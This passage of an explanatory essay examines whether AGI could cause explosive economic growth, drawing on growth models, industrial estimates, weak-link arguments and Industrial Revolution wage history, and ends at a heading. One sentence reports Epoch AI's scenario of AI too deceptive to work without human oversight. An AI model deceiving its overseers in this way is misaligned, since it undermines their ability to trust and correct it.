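Y is a year's output, K is capital (machines, buildings and other equipment), L is labour and A is productivity. The exponent a is capital's share of income, about one-third. Doubling both capital and labour doubles output. If the workforce stays the same, doubling capital raises output by only 26% (2 to the power of one-third is about 1.26), and ten times as much capital gives 2.2 times the output. In a bakery with four bakers, a second oven for each baker might help, but a tenth oven for each would stand idle.

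Eventually, investment only replaces capital that wears out. If people invest 25% of output each year and 5% of capital wears out each year, this happens once capital is worth five years' output, because 5% of that capital equals 25% of a year's output. Growth then stops unless productivity or the workforce increases.

### Machines that do all the work

If machines can do everything workers do, each new oven can come with a robot baker, and returns no longer fall as capital grows. Human labour eventually becomes too small a part of the total to matter, and the formula reduces to:

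Y = A × K

growth = s × A − d

Here s is the share of output that people save and invest, and d is the share of capital that wears out each year. A is now the value that a unit of capital yields in a year, which Trammell and Korinek describe as the number of machines a machine can build per year. The table keeps s at 25% and d at 5%.

| Yearly yield of a unit of capital (A) | Calculation | Growth per year | Years for output to double |
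|---|---|---|---|
| One-third of its value | 0.25 × 0.33 − 0.05 | 3.3% | 21 |
| All of its value | 0.25 × 1 − 0.05 | 20% | 3.8 |
| Twice its value | 0.25 × 2 − 0.05 | 45% | 1.9 |

In the first row, machines do all the work, but growth is still ordinary. Capital in rich countries is worth roughly three years' output, so the row's annual yield of one-third is about what capital produces today. Automation alone therefore need not cause explosive growth, because the machines also have to be cheap compared with what they produce. To reach 30% growth a year with the same rates of saving and wear, capital would have to yield 1.4 times its value each year, and so pay for itself in under nine months.

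Growth also depends on the saving rate and the depreciation rate, d. If people saved half of output instead of a quarter, growth in the first row would rise to 11.7%. Albrecht warns in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* that fast progress makes last year's equipment obsolete, which raises depreciation. If d were 20%, growth in the second row would fall from 20% to 5%. That is probably too pessimistic for physical output, because an outdated machine can still work, but investors do have to recover the loss in its value.

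Machines don't have to be cheap for automation to begin. As an economy accumulates equipment, wages rise, and robots that once cost too much become worth building. In one of Trammell and Korinek's models, this happens when:

capital per worker > cost of a robot that replaces one worker × a ÷ (1 − a)

If a is one-third, a robot that costs $1 million becomes worth building once the economy has more than $500,000 of capital per worker. Trammell and Korinek conclude that if machines that can do all work can be built, however expensive they are, rising wages will eventually make them profitable. But if robots are expensive, the growth that follows could still be slow, as in the first row of the table.

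Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, derives a similar formula for an economy where computers can do all valuable work. Output becomes proportional to the amount of compute and labour, and grows because companies keep adding compute.

Cunningham's draft essay *Taking AGI Literally* keeps the standard formula and counts AI systems as workers. Cunningham imagines 100 million of them, about one for each advanced AI chip likely to exist in 2030, with the number doubling every year. If the whole effective workforce doubles and capital stays the same, output is multiplied by 2 to the power of two-thirds, a rise of 59%, although Cunningham puts the rise at one-third. Investment from the extra output then adds capital, and growth approaches 100% a year. The example shows how much a rapidly growing workforce would matter, but Cunningham assumes the yearly doubling, whereas the Y = AK model gives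 the rate at which an economy could build its workers. He also assumes that one chip can do one person's work.

### When machines also do research

In the table above, each machine yields the same amount every year. If machines also do research, they can raise their own productivity, A. Suppose A rises from 1 to 1.2 and then to 1.4. With the same saving and wear, growth rises from 20% to 25% and then to 30%. More output pays for more machines, which do more research. Kremer's model has a similar loop, with people in place of machines.

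The loop can still fade if new ideas become too hard to find. Trammell and Korinek use this formula:

growth rate of A ∝ (research effort)^λ ÷ A^β

A higher λ means that extra researchers add more, and a higher β means that ideas get harder to find more quickly as technology advances. The important quantity is the ratio λ/β, which is similar to r in the model of AI software. Bloom and colleagues estimated in 2020 that this ratio is about one-third for the economy as a whole.

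With that estimate, automating research has a modest long-run effect if production still needs people. Technology grows in the long run at one-third of the rate of population growth when people do the research. This rises to half the rate of population growth when machines do it, because research effort then grows with output. If the population grows by 1% a year, automating research raises technology growth from 0.33% to 0.5% a year.

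The economy could still grow much faster for a while, because AI would add so many researchers at once. Trammell and Korinek calculate that if AI software were as capable and efficient as the human brain, the Nvidia chips in existence in early 2026 could run about 10 million virtual researchers, roughly the number of human researchers in the world. The stock of chips has been doubling about every ten months. Faster research would also speed up the development of machines that could take over production.

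The prospects change if machines do both. In Trammell and Korinek's model, growth then keeps accelerating if:

λ/β > 1 − capital's share in production

Today capital's share of income is about one-third, so the return to research, λ/β, would have to be above two-thirds, and the estimate for the whole economy is only half that. But as machines replace workers, capital's share approaches 1 and the threshold approaches zero, so even a low return to research is enough.

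Learning from experience could have the same effect as research. In *Data-Driven Automation* (2026), a larger economy generates more data, which make its machines more productive. Suppose A starts at 1 and rises by 26% whenever output grows tenfold. If 25% of output is saved and 5% of machines wear out each year, the stock of machines grows by 20% a year at first, by 26% when output is ten times as high and by 35% when it is 100 times as high. In the paper's own model, this acceleration makes output infinite at a finite date. Real output can't become infinite, so the model must eventually fail, but it could hold for long enough to produce very fast growth.

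Land could also limit growth again. If it can't be replaced completely and natural resources earn 5% of income, growth settles at 20 times the rate at which technology improves (1 ÷ 0.05). If technology improves by 1% a year, output grows by a steady 20% a year.

Trammell and Korinek's main results for long-run growth are as follows.

| What machines take over | Growth in the models |
|---|---|
| Production | Faster, and accelerating if technology keeps improving |
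| Production, with land as a partial limit | Faster but steady |
| Research, if ideas get harder to find quickly | Somewhat faster but steady |
| Research, if returns to research are high | Accelerating |
| Production and research | Accelerating in nearly all cases |

The results depend more on automating production than on automating research. A company whose AI can do all its research but can't build or run a factory would be in the third or fourth row. Trammell and Korinek don't estimate how likely each case is.

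### The odds of explosive growth

In a 2021 report for Open Philanthropy, Tom Davidson examined whether advanced AI could make world output grow by more than 30% a year. He argued that if AI lets capital replace labour, it could restart the feedback that sped up growth until birth rates fell. *A note on historical economic growth*, a Cold Takes blog post that cites his report, says most mainstream growth models imply explosive growth from such technology. Garfinkel doubts the ancient data used to show that growth has been speeding up for thousands of years. According to the post, the theoretical case for explosive growth would survive even without that long acceleration, though the overall case would be somewhat weaker.

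*Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), a review by Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, identifies three possible causes of explosive growth. AI workers could restore increasing returns to scale, their numbers could grow very quickly, and automating many tasks in a short time could greatly increase output.

The most important of these causes is increasing returns. If an economy doubled its factories, machines and workers, it could double its output by copying everything it already did. More workers would also produce more ideas, as in Kremer's model, so output would more than double. Unlike the human workforce, an AI workforce could double on demand. The third cause could apply even without full automation. If AI took over most tasks within ten years, the gains from those tasks alone could produce a burst of growth.

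Erdil and Besiroglu also consider nine counterarguments, including regulation and production bottlenecks, and find most of them unlikely to be decisive. In *Explosive Growth from AI*, Epoch AI's summary of the review, they put the odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century at "about even", and later put the odds of growth of 30% or more at perhaps slightly better than even. Both estimates include the chance that AI never becomes good enough, so the odds assuming AGI should be higher. They consider high confidence unwarranted, partly because economists have done little work on the question.

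The agreement between Davidson's report and this review is weaker evidence than two independent results would be. Sam Hammond, a critic of both, points out in the Foundation for American Innovation's *The limits to explosive growth* that they draw on the same type of model, particularly Y = AK. If real economies don't behave as these models predict after automation, both conclusions are in doubt.

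### Binder's estimate from industrial data

Whether growth is closer to 3% or 45% depends on how much a machine would yield in a year, which the models do not determine. In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026), Damon Binder of Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) tries to answer this with data on American industry. He estimates that a fully automated economy could double its physical output about every year, even without new technology.

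Binder starts with US government tables for 2017 that show what each of 402 industries buys from the others. The entry for aluminium smelting, for example, includes the electricity and ore it needs. Other tables show how much equipment each industry uses and how fast it wears out. He replaces the workers in each industry with robots and computers and adds their cost. He then uses a method developed by the mathematician John von Neumann to calculate the fastest rate at which all the industries could grow together if they reinvested everything.

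Suppose an industry has machines worth $100 that produce $120 of goods a year. After spending $40 on materials and energy and $10 on replacing worn parts, it has $70 left for new machines. If it reinvests all of that, it grows by 70% a year. Binder does this calculation for hundreds of industries at once, so that none of them runs short of what the others supply.

Robots could cost little compared with the labour they replace. Binder assumes a $30,000 robot that works around the clock and replaces labour worth $30 an hour. It would do about $263,000 of work a year and pay for itself in six weeks. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) assumes a $100,000 robot that returns $250,000 a year and so pays for itself in about five months. These payback times don't measure how fast the whole economy could grow, because wages would fall as robots competed for jobs, and building robots requires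 factories and metal. Binder therefore needs the industry tables to estimate that growth.

*The AI Industrial Explosion*, a more technical series by Binder, gives a central growth rate that implies a doubling in less than 11 months, assuming that factories run about as hard as they could in a national emergency. If robots and computing cost ten times as much and factories run as they do now, the doubling takes just over two years. In Binder's main case, the doubling still takes well under two years when he allows for the time it takes to build factories.

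These results seem to conflict with the first row of the Y = AK table. If capital yields only a third of its value a year, growth can't exceed 28% even when people save everything (0.33 − 0.05). Binder's economy grows faster because it consists mostly of heavy industry and its factories run for more hours. Today's capital includes houses, shops and offices, which don't make machines. *The AI Industrial Explosion* adds that an economy without human workers could do without driver's cabs and payroll systems, which the central estimate still includes.

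His estimate is therefore a maximum for 2017 production methods, and people would have to give up almost all consumption to reach it. If they reinvested half of output, Binder calculates, the economy would double every 20 months. By simple proportion, reinvesting a quarter would mean a doubling every 40 months, or about 23% growth a year. That is less than the 30% in Davidson's report, but many times the current growth rate of rich economies. However, Binder measures physical output and doesn't convert it into GDP. A country could double its production of steel and robots every year while its provision of haircuts and childcare, if people still provided them, grew much more slowly.

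Growth would also start slowly, because the automated factories don't exist yet. In *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder models an automated sector that reinvests its output and also receives a share of the existing economy's output every year. The time until total output has doubled is:

ln(1 + g × k ÷ i) ÷ g

If the automated sector can double every year and needs capital worth three years of today's output to match today's economy, investing 5% of today's output in it each year leads to the first doubling of the economy after about 5.4 years. Investing 20% shortens that to 3.5 years. In Binder's more detailed simulation, electricity production doubles in about four years and again in another two.

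The estimate depends most on the assumption that AGI could do physical work. Binder argues that an AI able to do every remote job, including engineering and animation, would already need spatial reasoning and real-time control. He thinks poor control limits robots more than poor hardware does. People have used remote-controlled machines to handle radioactive material since the 1940s and, more recently, to perform surgery, so the hardware can do skilled work when a competent person controls it.

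These examples support his point for particular tasks, but such machines were expensive and operators used them mainly where a person couldn't be present. Binder's argument assumes robots that are cheap, durable and able to do most industrial jobs day and night. He cites a child-sized robot that already sells for about $13,500 and Tesla's reported target of $20,000 for a full-size one, but the technical series puts the current cost of humanoid robots in the low hundreds of thousands of dollars. His argument also assumes more than several definitions of AGI require. Hendrycks and colleagues leave motor skills out of their ten abilities, so a system could score 100% on their test without being able to control a robot that lays bricks.

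## What could limit or delay the growth

The models that predict explosive growth assume that machines can do nearly everything. If people still have to do some of the work, that work can limit the growth of the whole economy, however productive the machines become. Even machines that could do everything would take time to build and put to use.

### Tasks left to people

Suppose output requires two kinds of work, and having more of one only partly makes up for a shortage of the other. If the two are equally important and the elasticity of substitution between them is 0.5, the formula is:

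Y = 1 / (0.5/x₁ + 0.5/x₂)

Y is output, and x₁ and x₂ are the amounts of each kind of work. If both are 1, output is 1. If machines do ten times as much of the first kind, output rises to 1 ÷ (0.05 + 0.5), or about 1.8. If they do an unlimited amount of it, the first term falls to zero and output is 1 ÷ 0.5, or 2. For example, a building firm with unlimited free drawings would still need an electrician for each house.

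If machines take over 90% of the work, the weights become 0.9 and 0.1, and the limit rises from 2 to 1 ÷ 0.1 = 10. At 95% the limit is 20, so automating the last few tasks raises it the most.

These limits assume that people whose work is automated don't move into the remaining work. If they all did, and were equally good at it, x₂ would double in the first example and output could reach 4. But few architects could quickly become electricians.

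Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, call the remaining tasks "weak links". The idea goes back to another model by Kremer, named after the O-ring, the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle *Challenger* in 1986. Jones and Tonetti, two economists at Stanford, give a general formula for the gain from unlimited free automation:

new output ÷ old output = (1 ÷ (1 − s))^(σ ÷ (1 − σ))

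Here s is the share of GDP now spent on the automated tasks, and σ is the elasticity of substitution. The table applies the formula to several cases.

| What machines do without limit | Gain if σ = 0.3 | Gain if σ = 0.5 | Gain if σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software (2% of GDP) | 0.9% | 2% | 6% |
| All cognitive work (one-third of GDP) | 19% | 50% | 3.4 times the output |
| Half of all work | 35% | 2 times the output | 8 times the output |
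| 90% of all work | 2.7 times the output | 10 times the output | 1,000 times the output |

The results depend heavily on σ. Jones and Tonetti use 0.3, the average in a 2022 review of studies on how easily capital replaces labour. Other recent studies they cite found values between 0.4 and 0.7. Jones and Tonetti argue that the right value for tasks is lower than these estimates, which also include the effect of companies handing more tasks to machines. However, all the estimates are based on earlier machines, which could not do as many different jobs as an AGI could.

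### Baumol's cost disease

In the 1960s the economist William Baumol observed that a Beethoven string quartet takes as many musicians and minutes to play as it did when Beethoven wrote it. Factory workers produce far more than they used to, so their wages have risen. Orchestras have to pay more too, or their musicians would find other jobs, and this makes concerts expensive compared with factory goods. People then spend a growing share of their money on things whose production has hardly improved, which slows growth in the whole economy. Economists call this Baumol's cost disease.

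The two-halves formula gives the same result. At first, people spend equal amounts on each half. When machines make the first half ten times as plentiful, its price falls so far that it accounts for only 9% of spending. Further improvements in those machines then add little to total output.

Something similar has happened with computers. Jones and Tonetti report that a chip now holds about 50 million times as many transistors as one did in the 1970s. Yet the share of American business income earned by computer equipment and software fell from about 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0% recently.

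In 2019 Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones showed that automation can continue indefinitely without speeding up growth. Suppose machines do their tasks at almost no cost, people do a share h of the tasks, and σ, the elasticity of substitution between tasks, is 0.5. If the amount of labour on each remaining task stays the same, output is proportional to 1/h. When h shrinks by 2% a year, output grows by about 2% a year, even though people end up doing almost none of the tasks. Like Trammell and Korinek, they found that growth could still explode if AI fully automated production and research.

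Jones and Tonetti tried to measure this process in the United States. In their data, the share of tasks done by people fell from 67% in 1950 to 19% in 2023, a decline of about 1.7% a year. They estimate that at least 87% of productivity growth would not have happened if companies had automated no new tasks after 1950 but had kept improving their existing machines. But they got the automation figures by asking ChatGPT to research them. If automation was half as fast as those figures show, their minimum estimate of how much faster machines improve than workers falls from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1.

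Jones and Tonetti's simulations of future growth vary widely with their assumptions. If automation continues at its historical pace, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13% higher than they would be with steady growth. If machines in every industry improve as fast as those in the computer industry, growth passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. Incomes then become infinite before 2060, unless people must do some tasks forever, in which case growth eventually falls to 0.5% a year, the assumed rate at which people improve.

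These figures are preliminary. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026), the slides for a talk Jones gave five weeks later, puts growth in 2040 at 13% in the fast scenario. In the slow scenario, the paths with and without full automation are indistinguishable for 75 years, so ordinary growth in the coming decades would not rule out an explosion in growth.

### Would AGI have weak links?

In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Coey (2026) argues that the two groups disagree largely because economists take weak links seriously. Many AI optimists reply that weak links are a feature of partial automation. Cunningham defines AGI as AI that can do every task any person can, including physical ones, so a human bottleneck would mean AGI had not yet arrived. On this view, economists who forecast modest growth are in effect forecasting that AGI is decades away.

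Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) makes the same argument with dates. Jones and Tonetti think that for several decades people will still care for confused dementia patients at night, rewire old buildings and run kindergartens. The blogger expects AI to beat people by about 2030 at whichever of these tasks growth requires, and so predicts growth of at least 30% a year by 2040. After that, the elasticity between human and machine tasks would stop mattering, because human labour would no longer be the scarce input. The forecast depends on general-purpose robots arriving around the end of this decade. The evidence is mostly AI's rapid progress on cognitive tasks, plus some research on robot dexterity.

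Cunningham's reply is correct for his definition, but many definitions of AGI don't require physical skills. If a system replaced all cognitive work and no physical work, the formula gives a gain of 19% to 50% for elasticities between 0.3 and 0.5. That would be very large for one technology, but it would happen only once. Faster research might then lead to robots that could do the physical work too.

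Machines also need energy, land and materials. Epoch AI considers these limits distant, since energy use could grow about 1,000-fold and cities could cover roughly 100 times as much land. But these estimates don't show how fast that growth could happen. If energy use grew by 30% a year along with output, it would increase 1,000-fold in about 26 years, and developers would have to find sites for power stations, build them and connect them at that pace.

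Governments could also slow growth by regulating AI. Epoch AI points out that large training runs need so much equipment that governments could probably enforce limits on them. It expects such limits to delay the technology rather than stop it, because training keeps getting cheaper and countries want the economic and military benefits. Cunningham adds that the more AI could produce, the stronger the incentive to evade the rules. But regulation can last despite large potential gains. Many rich cities, for example, have restricted house-building for decades although new homes there would be extremely valuable.

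Companies may also keep people in charge because they don't trust AI. Epoch AI considers a case in which AI is too unreliable or deceptive to do 25% of tasks without human oversight, and thinks that could be enough to prevent explosive growth. Output would be limited to four times today's level if σ, the elasticity of substitution between tasks, is 0.5, and to only 1.8 times if it is 0.3.

Finally, people may want some services from other people even if a machine does them equally well. Parents might insist on a human teacher, for example. Cunningham answers that over the past 200 years people have mostly done the opposite, replacing local musicians with recordings and local furniture makers with catalogues. He also notes that a taste for human teachers wouldn't stop the output of everything else from doubling. That is true of physical output, but Baumol's argument applies to GDP. If manufactured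 goods became almost free, people would spend most of their money on human services, and measured growth could be modest even if everything else were abundant.

### Acemoglu's estimate

In 2024 the economist Daron Acemoglu estimated how much AI would raise productivity over the next ten years. For small changes, the calculation is simple:

gain in productivity = share of work affected × average cost saving

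He started with research suggesting that the AI of the time could help with about 20% of work. Other research suggested that using it would be profitable for about 23% of that within ten years, which leaves 4.6% of all work (0.20 × 0.23). Early experiments with AI tools had found labour savings of about 27%, which is about 15% of total costs, since labour makes up a little over half of them. Multiplying 4.6% by 15% gives a gain of about 0.7% over the decade, or 0.07 percentage points a year.

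Other economists have used different inputs and got larger results. Aghion and Bunel estimated 0.5 to 1.3 points a year, and Filippucci and colleagues estimated 0.25 to 0.6, according to *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026). Because the inputs are multiplied together, moderate changes to each can greatly change the result. If AI could help with twice as much work, companies used it for twice the share of that work, and each use saved twice as much, Acemoglu's 0.07 would become 0.56.

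His estimate covered one decade and the AI available at the time, so it isn't a forecast for AGI, which would affect most work. It also largely leaves out AI's effect on research. Aghion and Bunel think productivity gains from AI will probably be temporary unless AI also automates the production of new ideas.

The first input now looks too low, because GPT-5.4 matched or beat professionals on 83% of OpenAI's office tasks. The cost saving may also be too low, depending on what researchers count as output, as recent data on programming show.

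### Much more code, slightly more software

*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. It compared each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from a year earlier. The tools ranged from autocomplete, which suggests the next few lines, to agents that work on a task without supervision.

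| What developers produced | Change after adopting all the tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17 times as many |
| Saved sets of changes ("commits") | Up 180% |
| Projects worked on | Up 50% |
| Released versions of software | Up 30% |

The gain shrinks at each stage because people still have to review the code, combine it with the rest of the program and decide what to release. Demirer and colleagues estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between the AI's output and the human work that follows, even lower than the 0.3 that Jones and Tonetti use for the whole economy.

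These results help to assess the 27% saving in labour costs that Acemoglu used. If developers worked the same hours as before, 180% more commits means that each commit took 64% less time. But 30% more releases means that each release took only 23% less time, slightly below Acemoglu's figure.

Consumers have noticed even less. Demirer and colleagues found more new apps in most of the four marketplaces they examined, but total use of new apps in the first three months after launch didn't rise. The extra apps may be poor, or users may need time to find them.

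The study probably misses some of the benefits. It doesn't cover software that companies write for their own use, and a count of releases doesn't show whether each one contains more improvements. It also came out in May 2026, before GPT-6 Astra. Still, AI tools are most advanced in programming, so the weak links there are a reason not to infer economic growth from how quickly AI completes tasks.

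### How long adoption takes

Electricity took decades to change manufacturing. In 1900, almost 20 years after the first public power stations opened, electric motors supplied less than 5% of the power in American factories. Their share reached about half around 1920. At first, many owners replaced one big steam engine with one big electric motor and kept the shafts and belts that carried power to the machines. The large gains came when they gave each machine its own motor, which let them arrange the factory around the flow of work, though this often required a new building.

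Jones says that electricity and computers each changed the economy over about 50 years. Steam took longer. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) points out that a desktop computer today is roughly 100 million times as powerful as the best machines of the early 1970s, yet American growth has stayed close to 2% a year. Jones suggests that such inventions may have kept growth from slowing. AI could likewise maintain growth without raising it.

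Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson argue that a useful technology can lower measured productivity at first, because companies put work into reorganising around it and their accounts don't record the new procedures as an asset. Suppose a company with 100 employees takes 10 of them off their normal work for a year to reorganise its records and procedures for AI. Its output falls by about 10%. Later, the same 100 employees produce 20% more than before. Economists call this dip and later rise the productivity J-curve. Weak productivity figures are therefore compatible with large gains later, but we would also see them if the reorganisation never raised output.

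Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* that AI, though important, will spread as electricity did. They distinguish between inventing an AI method, turning it into a product and getting people to use it, and argue that the speed of adoption depends on how quickly people, organisations and laws change. They expect adoption to be slowest where mistakes are dangerous, as with self-driving cars. Jones notes that more than 20 years have passed since a 2005 driverless race organised by DARPA, the American defence research agency.

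### Could AGI install itself?

AGI might spread faster than electricity because it could do much of the work of adopting it. A factory owner in 1900 needed engineers who understood electric motors, and there were few of them. An AGI could read a company's manuals, write the software to connect its systems and train its staff. Most companies would also use it over an internet connection they already have. If established companies refused to change, new ones could build their business around AGI from the start.

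Cunningham argues that even very slow adoption would only briefly delay the effects. If AGI doubles the economy's potential output every year, but actual output closes just 3.5% of the gap each year (a rate that would halve a fixed gap in about 20 years), output grows 3.5% in the first year, 10% in the second and 56% in the fifth. By then output has almost tripled, because potential output has grown 32-fold and even a small part of the gap is very large.

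The calculation assumes that potential output doubles whether or not anyone uses the AI. But companies would have to pay for new chips and robots from their revenue or from investors who expect revenue, so slow adoption would also slow the growth of potential output. An AGI also couldn't give itself access to a hospital's records or decide who is liable for its mistakes. Agents already write whole features for software companies without supervision, but human review still limits how much gets released.

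### What economists expect

Karger and colleagues asked several groups how AI would affect the American economy. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the survey ran from mid-October 2025 to the end of February 2026 and included 69 economists, 52 experts from the AI industry and AI policy, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. The median respondent in every group expected GDP to grow by 2.5% a year. Governments and companies typically forecast 2.0% for the medium term and 1.7% for the long term.

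Respondents also made forecasts for a scenario of rapid progress, in which AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030. It can do years of research in months or days, write a prize-worthy book and control a robot in any home or factory, as cheaply and reliably as people do these things today. For this scenario, economists expected growth of 3.5% a year by 2050. That would be a major change, since the economy would double in 20 years instead of the 28 it takes at 2.5%. But the United States grew about that fast after the Second World War, and 3.5% is far below the 30% in the explosive-growth models.

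Economists forecast low growth even though, on average, they gave a 61% chance to moderate or rapid AI progress by 2030. They based this on past growth rates, slow adoption, an ageing population, government policy and possible infrastructure shortages. They were much less certain about growth in the rapid scenario than about growth in general.

Cunningham finds these answers hard to believe. He calculates that experts expected annual growth to be only 1.5 percentage points higher under rapid progress than under slow progress, though the rapid scenario seems close to his own definition of AGI and leaves 20 more years for AI to improve. Some economists have told him their forecasts were low because AGI could either help or harm the economy. He replies that their pessimistic forecasts should then be worse under rapid progress than under slow progress, but they are better.

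Part of the gap may arise because the survey's scenario describes AI that surpasses people at "most" tasks, while Cunningham's AGI can do all of them. In a model with weak links, that difference can determine whether growth is ordinary or explosive. It probably doesn't explain the whole gap, because a robot that can work in any home or factory would leave few physical tasks for people.

Better AI may not soon settle the disagreement over growth. Karger and colleagues found that experts' long-run forecasts differ mainly because they disagree about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and less because of how quickly they expect it to arrive.

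## Wages, ownership and political power, then and now

Workers wouldn't automatically share in the growth that AGI might bring. During the Industrial Revolution, British output per worker rose for decades before most workers were much better off.

### Engels' pause

In 1845 Friedrich Engels accused England's industrialists of growing rich on the misery of wage earners. In *Engels' pause*, Allen (2009) found that output per worker rose by 46% between 1780 and 1840, while real wages (what workers' pay could buy) rose by only 12%, and he named the period after Engels. Average real wages didn't grow at all from 1800 to 1830. In the 60 years after 1840, output per worker rose by 90% and real wages by 123%.

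Historians dispute these figures. Crafts calculates that output per worker rose 39%, less than Allen's estimate, and points out that Allen's own index of living costs gives an 18% rise in real wages. Humphries and Weisdorf (2019), in *Unreal wages?*, used the pay of workers hired by the year, because historians who start from daily wages have to guess how many days people worked. Crafts reports that real wages rose 35% on their figures and 46.5% on Gregory Clark's. If Clark is right, wages kept up with output over the period as a whole. But Crafts sees no good reason to prefer either series, and Allen argues that some of Clark's changes made the index of living costs worse.

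Allen and Crafts also disagree about workers' share of national income. Allen estimates that it fell from 56% in 1800 to 44% in 1860, while Crafts estimates that it rose from 56% to 60%. They differ mainly because they adjust wages for different prices. Suppose a weaver's pay stays the same while the price of cloth halves and the price of bread doesn't change. The weaver can't buy more bread, but his employer has to sell twice as much cloth to pay him. The price of bread affects the weaver's standard of living, but his share of income depends on the price of the cloth he makes. Crafts used a price index for all British output that didn't exist when Allen wrote, so Crafts's estimate is probably better. He finds that profits grew mainly at the expense of landowners, whose rents fell from 22% of national income in 1770 to 8.5% in 1860.

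The period is therefore good evidence that workers' living standards can lag behind output for decades, but weaker evidence that factory owners took a growing share from workers.

### The handloom weavers

Some workers did far worse than the average. Machines at first helped the handloom weavers, who made cloth at home. According to *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson* (Acemoglu and Johnson, 2024), spinning 100 pounds of cotton took over 50,000 hours of work in the early 1700s and about 300 by 1795. More weavers were needed to turn the cheap yarn into cloth, and Crafts reports that the number of handloom weavers rose from 37,000 in 1780 to 240,000 in 1820. Their pay rose from 75 pence a week in 1770 to 276 in 1805, but fell back to 75 by 1830. By 1850 only 43,000 were left.

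The power loom eventually ruined handloom weaving, but it probably wasn't the only cause of the early fall in pay. By 1820 weavers' pay had dropped by more than half from its 1806 level, although Britain had only about 14,000 power looms. Weaving was easy to learn and needed little equipment, so too many people had taken it up. They also had few other jobs to move to. Cotton factories employed only 11,000 weavers in 1820, and some handloom weavers didn't want to give up their independence for factory discipline.

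The economist David Ricardo told Parliament in 1819 that machinery didn't reduce the demand for labour. Two years later he added a chapter to his main book saying he had changed his mind. In a letter that year he wrote that if machines could do all the work people did, "there would be no demand for labor".

### Why wages recovered

Allen's explanation is that capital eventually caught up with technology. The new methods needed factories, housing and railways, and extra workers were a poor substitute for these (Allen estimates an elasticity of substitution of about 0.2). Capital was scarce, so the rate of profit rose from about 10% to over 20%. Workers saved almost nothing, but owners reinvested part of their profits, and investment rose from about 6% of output in 1760 to 11% in the 1830s. Once there was enough capital for the growing workforce, wages rose along with productivity. In Allen's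 simulation, the pause disappears if the population doesn't grow, because there are then fewer new workers to equip.

Acemoglu and Johnson put more weight on new tasks. Railways and later industries created new kinds of jobs, which raised demand for labour, but these jobs became widespread only after about 1850. Crafts finds an earlier sign of the change in the lower middle class, which grew from 8.6% of families in 1798 to 15.4% in 1846.

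Acemoglu and Johnson also argue that workers need power to get a share of the gains. Before 1832, fewer than one in ten British men could vote, and the government stopped workers from bargaining together. When perhaps 60,000 people gathered in Manchester in 1819 to demand political reform, the authorities broke up the meeting by force in the Peterloo Massacre. Parliament didn't give many urban working men the vote until 1867 or fully legalise trade unions until 1871. Average wages were already rising by then, so these rights can't have started the recovery, though they may have helped to sustain it.

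AGI could weaken all three of these causes. More capital raised wages because each new factory needed workers, but an AGI could run the factory itself. An AGI could also do new kinds of work. *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) argues that new jobs mostly recombine old mental functions. Writing instructions for a chatbot, for example, means deciding what you want, putting it into words, reading the answer and trying again. A machine that could do each of these things could do the job. A strike has little effect on an employer who doesn't need the strikers, but people can vote whether or not they have a job.

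### Wages when machines take the last tasks

Korinek and Suh rank tasks by how much computing a machine needs to do them. As technology improves, machines can do more of the list. The table is a worked example of their model with three machines for every worker, an elasticity of substitution between tasks of 0.5, and machines that are as productive as people at any task they can do. Up to the last row, output per worker is:

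output = 1 / (f²/3 + (1 − f)²)

Here f is the share of tasks that machines can do, and the wage is output² × (1 − f)².

| Share of tasks machines can do | Output per worker | Wage | Workers' share of income |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 100% |
| 25% | 1.7 | 1.7 | 96% |
| 50% | 3 | 2.25 | 75% |
| 60% | 3.6 | 2.0 | 57% |
| 75% or more | 4 | 1 | 25% |

Wages rise at first because machines make some things plentiful, which raises the value of work that only people can do. They fall later as too many workers crowd into the few tasks left. Once machines do 75% of tasks, another worker is worth no more than another machine.

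More machines can postpone the fall in wages. With nine machines per worker instead of three, the wage at 75% automation would be 4 instead of 1. Korinek and Suh call this a race between automation and the accumulation of capital. But once machines can do everything, the wage in this example is 1 no matter how many machines there are.

In their simulations of AGI arriving within 5 or 20 years, the economy grows about ten times as fast as now, but wages collapse as machines approach full automation. If there are always enough tasks too complex for machines, wages can rise forever. In another scenario, AI suddenly takes over cognitive work but many other tasks remain. Wages collapse, then recover once there is enough new capital to make labour scarce again. This scenario is close to Allen's account of the nineteenth century, and is the more relevant one for definitions of AGI that leave out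 physical skills.

Policy can change these results. Korinek and Suh find that wages can keep growing if society reserves enough jobs, such as judge and priest, for people. Slowing automation would also help workers, though the lost output would grow over time.

### The same wage, a shrinking share

Restrepo also expects labour's share of income to approach zero, but this doesn't require wages to fall. In his model, a worker's wage moves towards the value of the compute that could do the same job. Machines take over all the work that growth depends on, and people may keep some of the rest. Fortune (2026) explains that most of today's jobs might survive because they aren't important enough to be worth automating.

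Suppose 100 workers each earn $50,000 a year in an economy with a total income of $7.5 million. Together they get $5 million, or two-thirds of the total. Then machines multiply until total income is $500 million. If the compute needed to replace a worker still costs $50,000 a year, employers will still pay each worker $50,000. The workers still get $5 million, but this is now only 1% of the total.

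But if the cost of that compute fell to $5,000, the wage would fall with it. A stable wage could also buy less if the owners of machines bid up the price of land and housing. So Restrepo's result is compatible with the collapse that Korinek and Suh describe. In both models, people end up earning what it would cost to have a machine do their work, and for many jobs that may be less than they earn today.

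### Will people keep paying for human work?

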